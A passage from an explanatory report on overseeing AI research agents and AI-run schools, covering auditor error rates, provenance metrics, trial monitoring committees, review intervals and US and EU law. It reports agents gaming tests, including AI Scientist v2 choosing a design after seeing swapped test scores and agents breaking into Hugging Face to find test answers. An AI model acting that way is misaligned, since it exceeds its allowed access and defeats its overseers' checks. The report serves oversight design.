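| Flawed cases detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
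| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The F1 score combines the share of flaws that the auditor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The auditor did about as well as a coin toss when it had only the paper. Logs and code helped it most in detecting training on the test data, where the share of correct verdicts rose from 45.5 to 80 per cent.

The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The auditor was a small Google model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers, and the results support this recommendation.

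False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If 100 of 1,000 experiments have a flaw, an auditor with these rates catches 78 of them but also flags 270 sound experiments. Only about 22 per cent of its alarms are right, so a person has to check each alarm before acting on it. The audit can still be worthwhile. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes a researcher who had an AI test the algorithms in his own published papers. The AI flagged an error in one, and after investigating, he asked the journal to retract the paper.

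Some flaws are easier to prevent than to detect. Both systems chose which result to report after seeing scores on the final test. Luo and colleagues swapped these scores to make the design that did worst in training appear to do best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 then picked that design in 49 per cent of trials, up from none before the swap. A laboratory can prevent this by having another group run the final test and withholding the scores from the agent until it has committed to a design.

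### Tracing each claim to its evidence

Complete logs can be too long for anyone to read, and they show what an agent did without showing why the evidence supports its conclusions. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, therefore propose linking every claim to the evidence for it and against it. They suggest four measures, shown here for an imaginary yearly report with 20 claims from the battery laboratory:

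| Measure | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | How many claims can a reader trace to a source? | 18 of 20 |
| Provenance soundness | How many of the cited sources really support the claim? | 24 of 30 |
| Contradiction transparency | How many conflicts in the evidence does the report mention? | 2 of 5 |
| Audit effort | How long does an expert need to check a claim? | 6 minutes |

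An expert who spends six minutes on each claim could check all 20 in two hours. Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking must take far less effort than doing the research, because otherwise automating the research has little practical value. They would also block unverified claims from being used in later work. Without such a block, an agent that wrongly concludes in March that a material is unstable could keep basing decisions on that conclusion until November.

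Critics object that keeping all these links is slow and expensive. Rasheed and colleagues reply that software can check a link in milliseconds, and that reconstructing the reasoning afterwards costs more. That is plausible, but they offer only a proposal and a worked example, not a trial on a long project. Contradiction transparency is also hard to measure, because somebody has to find the conflicts that the agent missed. An agent's stated reasons can be incomplete, so a link to raw data deserves more trust than a link to an explanation.

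### How clinical trials do it

A *data monitoring committee* is a group of experts who review a trial's results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. It can see what individual doctors can't, such as the extra deaths in the heart-drug trial CAST.

The US drug regulator, the FDA, sets out how these committees should work in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Members should have no financial stake in the result and no other role in running the trial. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. A written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient joins, lists the meetings, the data members will see and the recommendations they can make. The sponsor, who is responsible for the trial, normally doesn't see the interim comparison.

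For example, the protocol *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes the oversight of a trial that tests whether patients can safely stop taking antibiotics. Two clinicians and a statistician review the results after 40, 100 and 200 patients. They tell the trial's leaders only whether to continue or stop. The first two reviews were more than two years apart, in May 2023 and October 2025, because their timing depends on the number of patients.

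Clinical trials usually require stronger evidence to stop early for benefit than for harm, which the FDA says is usually appropriate. Each look at the data gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, also warn that trials stopped after a favourable interim result can exaggerate the benefit. The best of 500 battery mixtures was probably lucky for the same reason. A research project could likewise suspend an agent as soon as it breaks a limit, but require an independent repeat before announcing a success.

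### Where the comparison with trials fails

Unlike a clinical trial, which is designed to answer a fixed question, a research programme is supposed to change course as results come in. The FDA advises that a monitoring committee should not redesign a trial after seeing how the groups compare, because that knowledge could bias the changes. Experts who review a research programme have to suggest changes after seeing results, and may then become attached to their own suggestions. The laboratory could ask some experts to advise on direction and others, who had no part in that advice, to judge the finished results.

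Trials can also keep interim results from the people who run them. But an AI agent needs its results to choose the next experiment, so a laboratory can hide only the final test from it.

Most research programmes have no comparison group either, so the experts can't tell what the abandoned materials would have become. Giving a tenth of the budget to a scientist who chooses experiments without the agent would provide some comparison.

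Committees that monitor clinical trials generally only give advice. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, found this in all 13 charters they examined. Only three charters set a deadline for the trial's leaders to respond, and only two covered disputes between the leaders and the committee. One of those two let the committee disband but barred its members from making its recommendation public. Eckstein and colleagues examined only the charters they could obtain, so the 13 may not be typical.

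Advice from experts may be too weak a check on an AI project, because an agent could run hundreds of experiments while its owner considers a warning. A funder can give the experts more power by releasing money and computing time for each stage only after they approve it.

### How often should people review the work?

Frequent reviews use up experts' time, and rare ones let the agent drift for longer. Suppose drift starts at a rate of q per week, a drifted week wastes w person-days of work and a review costs c person-days. If people review the project every T weeks, drift starts on average halfway between two reviews and lasts T/2 weeks. The average weekly cost of reviews and drift is

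c/T + qwT/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of reviews, c/T, but increases the cost of drift, qwT/2. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(qw))

Suppose a review takes 2 person-days, each week of drifted work wastes 10, and drift starts about once every ten weeks (q = 0.1). Reviewing every √(4/1) = 2 weeks then minimizes the total time lost, with reviews and drift each using one person-day a week.

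Reviewers also miss some drift. If reviews are T weeks apart and each catches drift with probability p, the drift lasts T(1/p − 1/2) weeks on average. At p = 0.5 it lasts 1.5T weeks, three times as long as with perfect reviews. The interval that uses the fewest person-days then falls to √(4/3), or about 1.2 weeks, and the weekly total rises from 2 to about 3.5 person-days. It may therefore be better to improve the reviews than to hold more of them.

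The square root makes the interval fairly insensitive to errors in the estimates:

| Change to the example, with perfect reviews | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks |
| Drift is ten times rarer | 6.3 weeks |
| A drifted week wastes four times as much | 1 week |
| An automatic check takes ten minutes of a person's time | 1 working day |

Nobody has measured q for a multi-year project. People changed the direction of the ten-week run several times, so assuming one drift in ten weeks may be optimistic for a similar agent. The formula also assumes that drift is fairly rare and that every drifted week does the same damage. If later experiments build on a false result, the damage grows each week, and the reviews should be closer together.

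An agent that works ten times as fast will probably drift ten times as often and waste ten times as much per week. The most efficient interval between reviews shrinks from two weeks to one working day, and the reviews take 10 person-days a week. It makes sense to schedule reviews by the amount of work done, as the antibiotics trial schedules them by number of patients. But a laboratory may have to slow the agent down if it can't find enough reviewers.

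### What the reviews cost

A two-day review every two weeks takes 156 person-days over three years, or well over half a working year. Few outside experts have that much time. The laboratory's own staff could do the routine reviews, and outside experts could meet every few months and before any decision that is hard to reverse, such as dropping a family of materials.

Reviewers may also start to approve everything by habit. After twenty good reports, they may be tempted to skim the next one. This is hard to detect from a long run of approvals alone, because approval is often correct. The FDA notes that monitoring committees also most often recommend that a trial continue as designed.

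A laboratory could test its reviewers by planting known flaws in some of the records, as Luo and colleagues did for their AI auditor. If the reviewers find five of ten, p is roughly 0.5, although ten flaws give only a crude estimate. The laboratory should remove the planted flaws before anyone uses the records. Reviewers could also write down their own view of the evidence before they read the agent's recommendation.

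Reviews can also slow discovery. If the agent has to wait three days for approval every two weeks, the project loses about a fifth of its time. Tests already running could continue during the review, so only the next stage would have to wait.

Fixed predictions may also discourage an agent from trying experiments whose outcome nobody can guess. The laboratory could label some experiments as exploratory and require no prediction for them. If one produces an interesting finding, the agent would have to make a prediction based on it and test that prediction on new data before the project relies on the finding. Ai2 points out that research rarely follows a fixed plan and that agents are still hard to steer over long investigations. The head therefore needs a way to change the aims partway through, and should record the old aims and the reason for the change.

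### When lighter review is enough

Much research doesn't need a monitoring committee. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, notes that many trials don't have one, typically because they are short or have few known risks. The same reasoning applies to AI research whose answers are quick and easy to check. An agent that writes proofs in Lean could work for weeks without stopping for review, as long as a person checks the problem statement at the end. A mistake along the way would waste little more than computing time.

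Hoifung Poon, chief AI officer of the drug company Recursion, said at the Ai2 event that tasks people already know how to do, such as searching records, are relatively easy to verify. A new biological mechanism or an unexpected experiment, by contrast, often needs further analysis and replication before anyone knows whether the idea is right.

Most long projects contain both kinds of work, so the level of review can vary with the decision:

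| Decision in the battery laboratory | Time until a reliable check | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Which simulation to run next | An hour | Automatic checks, with people reading a small sample |
| Which mixtures to charge and drain | Two weeks | Staff read the records every two weeks |
| Whether to drop a family of materials | Three years | Outside experts approve it first |
| Whether to change the aim or the final test | No quick check exists | The head and the funder decide |

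An agent's access needs limits even when its results are easy to check. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and checking that their answers were correct would not have shown how they got them.

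## What oversight does an AI-run education need, and what does the law require?

An AI-run education needs exams that the software's supplier doesn't control, an adult who can change or stop the programme, and a way back to ordinary school. Current law requires only some of this. Texas lets families spend public money at Alpha's schools without checking whether the teaching works, and the EU's main duties for high-risk education software do not apply until December 2027.

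An AI-run education needs different oversight from AI-run research for three reasons. A laboratory can repeat a failed experiment, but a child can't relive a year of childhood, so the school needs early warnings of problems and a way to end the arrangement. Her parents or school district chose the arrangement for her, so somebody has to ask her about it and be accountable for it. Harm can also take years to appear, as it did in the Chinese entrance exams, so good marks in the first year don't rule it out.

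### Exams that the software has no part in

The child should sit a paper exam without AI at least once a year. Someone other than the supplier has to write and mark it, because a supplier that controls both the lessons and the exam can raise results by tailoring the lessons to the questions. The school can compare the exam results with the software's records. If she ranks ahead of 80 per cent of children her age in the software's records but 50 per cent in the exam, the software's quizzes may be too easy or a chatbot may be doing her work.

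A single child's result is imprecise. On a test with a reliability of 0.9, the chance error in one score is √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32 standard deviations, and the error in the change between two scores is about 0.45. If the school investigates every child who falls by 0.4 or more relative to her age group, it will catch half of those who have really fallen by 0.4, but it will also investigate about one in five of those who haven't fallen at all. This error rate is acceptable if the first step is an hour with a teacher, but a single fall is a poor reason to move a child to another school.

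The average for 100 pupils has a measurement error of only about 0.045, though it is somewhat less certain than that because children progress at different rates. An average fall of 0.2 would still stand out, and the school should treat it as a sign that something is wrong with the programme.

The school should also test what she remembers. A teacher could pick ten topics at random that the software recorded as mastered three months earlier, and set one question on each. A child who remembers 80 per cent of her topics will get five or fewer right only about 3 per cent of the time, while one who remembers half will do so about 62 per cent of the time. Other tests should ask her to apply what she learned in a new setting, such as adapting a recipe for four people to feed six.

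### People who can step in

One named adult should have the authority to overrule the software and stop the programme. That adult needs enough time and knowledge of the subject to recognise a problem. Unbound planned 33 pupils per guide, so spending half an hour a month with each pupil would take a guide 16.5 hours. That is manageable, but a guide hired to motivate children may not notice that one of them doesn't understand fractions.

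The people who oversee the school should not profit from its software. The Texas Tribune reports that at least two state education boards objected to plans for Alpha's co-founder MacKenzie Price and her husband, Andy, to sit on the board of a charter school that would pay their companies. In 2024 Andy Price promised that independent Arizona residents would form a majority of Unbound's board by the end of the year. Both Prices were still members in June 2026, though independent residents may still have held a majority.

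The child should have a say too. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them, and requires adults to weigh those views according to the child's age and maturity. The United States has not ratified the convention, but a school there can still follow the principle. Someone from outside the school could talk to the child each term, away from the software.

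An AI can influence what a child enjoys, so her general satisfaction is weak evidence. Asking whether she sleeps well, whom she plays with and what she would change would be more useful. A nine-year-old's wish to leave should lead to a review within weeks, though it shouldn't settle the matter. The school should keep her answers out of the data used to train or adjust the software, because they could make it better at pleasing her.

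### Leavers, the way back and later life

The school should publish its pupils' starting scores, how many leave, and the leavers' last results. Suppose 100 pupils join and, over a year, 30 make half a year's progress and then leave, while the other 70 make 1.5 years' progress. The school can advertise 1.5 years, although the average for everyone who joined is 1.2.

Before the child starts, her parents should know which ordinary school would take her back. Every year, the programme should check which subjects she would be behind in if she returned. Even families who are happy with the programme may need that school, because schools sometimes close. Texas shut Texas Preparatory School, which had worked with Alpha, but let it finish the school year. A start-up that runs out of money may give less notice.

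Researchers should also follow the pupils into adulthood, including those who left. This can't help the first pupils, but later families would learn whether early gains lasted. Parents can consent to the study at first, and the pupils can decide at 18 whether to stay in it.

### One pupil over three years

Suppose a nine-year-old starts at an AI-run school in September 2027. Nobody has tested a schedule like this one, and the thresholds are only examples:

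| Date | Check | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Paper exams for a baseline; parents confirm the named adult and a school she could return to | Either is missing | She doesn't start |
| November 2027, then every term | Private talk with someone from outside the school | She is anxious, isolated or wants to leave | The named adult reviews the programme within two weeks |
| February 2028 | Surprise test on ten topics from the autumn | Five or fewer right | A teacher goes over the topics again before the software moves her on |
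| June 2028 | Outside exam | She falls by 0.4 standard deviations | A teacher works with her, and she sits another exam in September |
| September 2028 | Second exam, if needed | It confirms the fall | A teacher takes over that subject |
| February 2029 | Practical task, such as planning and costing a garden | She can't use mathematics that the software says she knows | A teacher finds the gap and changes her lessons |
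| June 2029 | Outside exam for everyone who joined with her, including leavers | The average falls by 0.2 | The school suspends the software in that subject |
| January 2030 | Choice of her next mathematics course | The software recommends one that rules out later options | Her parents and a teacher decide after hearing from her |
| June 2030 | Final exam and a plan for her next school | She is behind in any subject | She gets extra lessons before she moves |

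Her parents and the named adult should also review the programme in June 2029, and it should end unless they renew it. By then she will have had two years of AI-directed lessons, long enough for some delayed harm to appear. The researchers could contact her again at 18 and 25, around 2036 and 2043.

These checks might take 20 hours over three years, which is less than 1 per cent of her time at school. The supplier should not see the exam questions in advance, and the examiners should change them every year.

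### How three US states judged the same model

In summer 2025, the Texas State Board of Education voted 10 to 3 against letting Alpha's leaders open a publicly funded charter school. Churchill (2026) reports in *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool* that members were concerned about AI teaching, screen time and the dramatic test gains Alpha's leaders presented.

Alpha then gained access to public money through the state's new voucher programme, which helps families pay for private school. Lawmakers put the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, in charge of it. According to The Texas Tribune, the comptroller's office checked only that a school:

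- operates in Texas
- has accreditation from an approved organisation
- has been open for at least two years
- gives annual standardised tests

Alpha had roughly quadrupled its Texas schools in a year, to more than 30, and the voucher programme accepted most of them. A spokesperson for the programme said of the board's concerns, "That wasn't relevant." The comptroller was applying the law as written, but under these criteria a school only has to give a test, whatever the results.

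Three months after the board's vote, the state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, agreed to talk with Alpha's associates about using the platform in ordinary public schools. Churchill reports that Morath's agency didn't need the board's approval to help, and that at least three Texas districts now use the platform. A child in one of these districts may get the software because of where she lives, without her family applying as they would to a private or charter school.

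The Arizona State Board for Charter Schools approved Unbound Academy by four votes to three, but with lower enrolment limits than the founders wanted, according to its *December 2024 Meeting Minutes* (2025). The founders wanted 250 pupils at first, rising in steps to 1,000, and the board allowed 200, rising to 800. The member who proposed the change said the market was "very saturated". A limit also reduces the number of children a bad programme can harm. But the motion did not make growth depend on results, so the school can double to 400 pupils after a year in which only 10 per cent passed in mathematics.

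Pennsylvania rejected an application from the same organisation in January 2025. Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025) reports that the state called the teaching model "untested". The application didn't list the courses and had no adequate plan for pupils with disabilities. State law requires officials to consider five criteria for a proposed online charter school, including whether it would enable pupils to meet academic standards. Gettysburg Connection's *AI charter proposal invigorates school choice debate* reports that the application fell short on all five.

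Pennsylvania's approach protects children from a weak proposal, but a new kind of school can't produce much evidence about ordinary pupils until some state approves it. Arizona's approach produces that evidence but exposes children to the risk. A state could instead let the school admit 200 pupils by lottery and allow it to grow only if those pupils do at least as well as the applicants who lost the lottery.

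American laws aimed at AI in teaching are mostly narrow. A 2025 Illinois law stops community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in a course, but it doesn't cover schools. In Texas, public bodies, including school districts, must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

Older laws can matter more. Emert points out in *Arizona's First AI-Powered Charter School is Redefining Learning* that federal law entitles a child with a disability to an education designed to let her make progress. Unbound's plan for 25 minutes per subject, with full mastery before moving on, might not meet that standard for every child. But Arizona's flexible rules on teaching hours may allow two hours of academic work a day, because projects and independent study can count towards the annual total.

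### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats education software as high-risk if it decides admissions, evaluates learning, determines a pupil's level of education or watches for cheating in tests. The supplier must manage risks, document the system, record its operation and design it so that people can override or stop it. For most education software, the supplier assesses its own compliance.

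The school must assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell pupils that it is using the system to make or support decisions about them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months of logs would not be enough to investigate a loss that appears after two years.

Software that directs lessons makes many kinds of decision, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat them differently:

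| What the software does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Adjusts the difficulty of exercises | Not high-risk |
| Helps a child who chooses to use it at home, without leading to a recognised certificate | Not high-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that a teacher uses for grades | High-risk |
| Recommends the next grade or a higher-level course | High-risk |
| Infers pupils' emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

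The EU ban on inferring emotions already applies, so a school there probably could not use webcams to "capture emotional feedback", as Emert reports Unbound planned to do.

The distinction between exercises and courses is harder to defend over several years. If software keeps giving a child easy fractions, she may not be ready for algebra, however carefully a person later chooses her course. The text of the AI Act covers software that evaluates learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used "to steer the learning process". That seems to describe adaptive lessons, but the draft guidelines limit this category to evaluations that count towards a final decision.

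An AI-run school's main system would probably be high-risk anyway, because it also decides when a pupil moves up a level. But a supplier could try to avoid the duties for high-risk systems by leaving that decision to a teacher and having the AI do everything else. The guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

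The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties for high-risk education software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Software already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The nine-year-old who starts in September 2027 could therefore finish all three years before the duties apply to her school's software. If the school is private, the duties might never apply to the version she used. But suppliers often update learning software, and a large enough redesign would end the exemption.

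Even when the duties apply, they leave out most of the safeguards she needs:

| Safeguard | Texas voucher criteria | EU duties for high-risk software |
|---|---|---|
| Outside exam without AI | Annual standardised test, with no required result | None |
| Tests of memory and use in new settings | None | None |
| Adult who can stop the software | None | Required |
| The child's own say | None | The school informs her but need not ask her |
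| Published starting scores and leavers | None | None |
| Way back to ordinary school | None | None |
| Follow-up into adulthood | None | None |

International guidance covers some of the gaps but has no legal force. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI proposed a minimum age of 13 for using it in the classroom, which would exclude the nine-year-old. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children asks governments and companies to involve children in decisions about systems that affect them. The European Commission has also updated its non-binding ethical advice for teachers, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

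### Parental choice, or children as test subjects?

People who want families to have this option compare it with the schools children attend now. In GovTech's *AI System Will Drive Academics at New Virtual Charter School*, MacKenzie Price argues that an ordinary class moves on even when a pupil hasn't understood. Price wants families to have access without paying tuition, and asks, "Why would we not try?" Julie Pickren, who voted for Alpha's charter in Texas, thinks individual lessons could help pupils in struggling districts. Children in failing schools also lose years of learning. Wealthy families can already buy this education, so refusing to fund it mainly limits poorer ones.

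In *Time for a Pause* (2024), Williamson, Molnar and Boninger argue that unregulated AI would turn pupils and teachers into "involuntary test subjects". They want schools to stop adopting AI until lawmakers have set up effective public oversight. They also want each state to have an independent body that reviews educational software before schools use it and periodically afterwards. They warn that once AI is part of a school's routines, removing it could mean dismantling those routines.

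Every new curriculum is untested at first, so calling the children "test subjects" is not a decisive objection. But a properly run experiment has consent, a comparison group and rules for stopping. A school that adopts software without these exposes children to the same risk and learns much less about whether the software works.

Parents also need reliable information to choose well. Suppose a programme is equally likely to add 0.2 standard deviations a year to a child's progress or to take 0.2 away, and that she returns to normal progress if she leaves. Her parents keep her there for three years if it helps and withdraw her as soon as they discover that it doesn't:

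| When her parents discover the harm | Average effect over three years |
|---|---|
| After one year | +0.2 |
| After two years | +0.1 |
| After three years | 0 |

An early outside exam makes the same programme a better choice, so people who believe in parental choice have good reason to want the exam.

Both sides could probably accept outside exams, published figures on starting scores and leavers, a named adult and a way back. These measures would leave parents free to choose the school and give critics much of the evidence they say is missing. Alpha could also benefit, because good results alongside published intake figures would help answer the charge that it picks children who would succeed anywhere. The two sides would still disagree about whether a state should approve software before any child uses it, and whether private schools should have to follow the state curriculum.

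They may also disagree about what to do when most pupils are doing badly but one is thriving. Her parents' wish to keep her there is reasonable, and so is the state's wish to protect the others. A state could let her stay as long as she keeps doing well in outside exams, while barring the school from admitting new pupils until its results improve.
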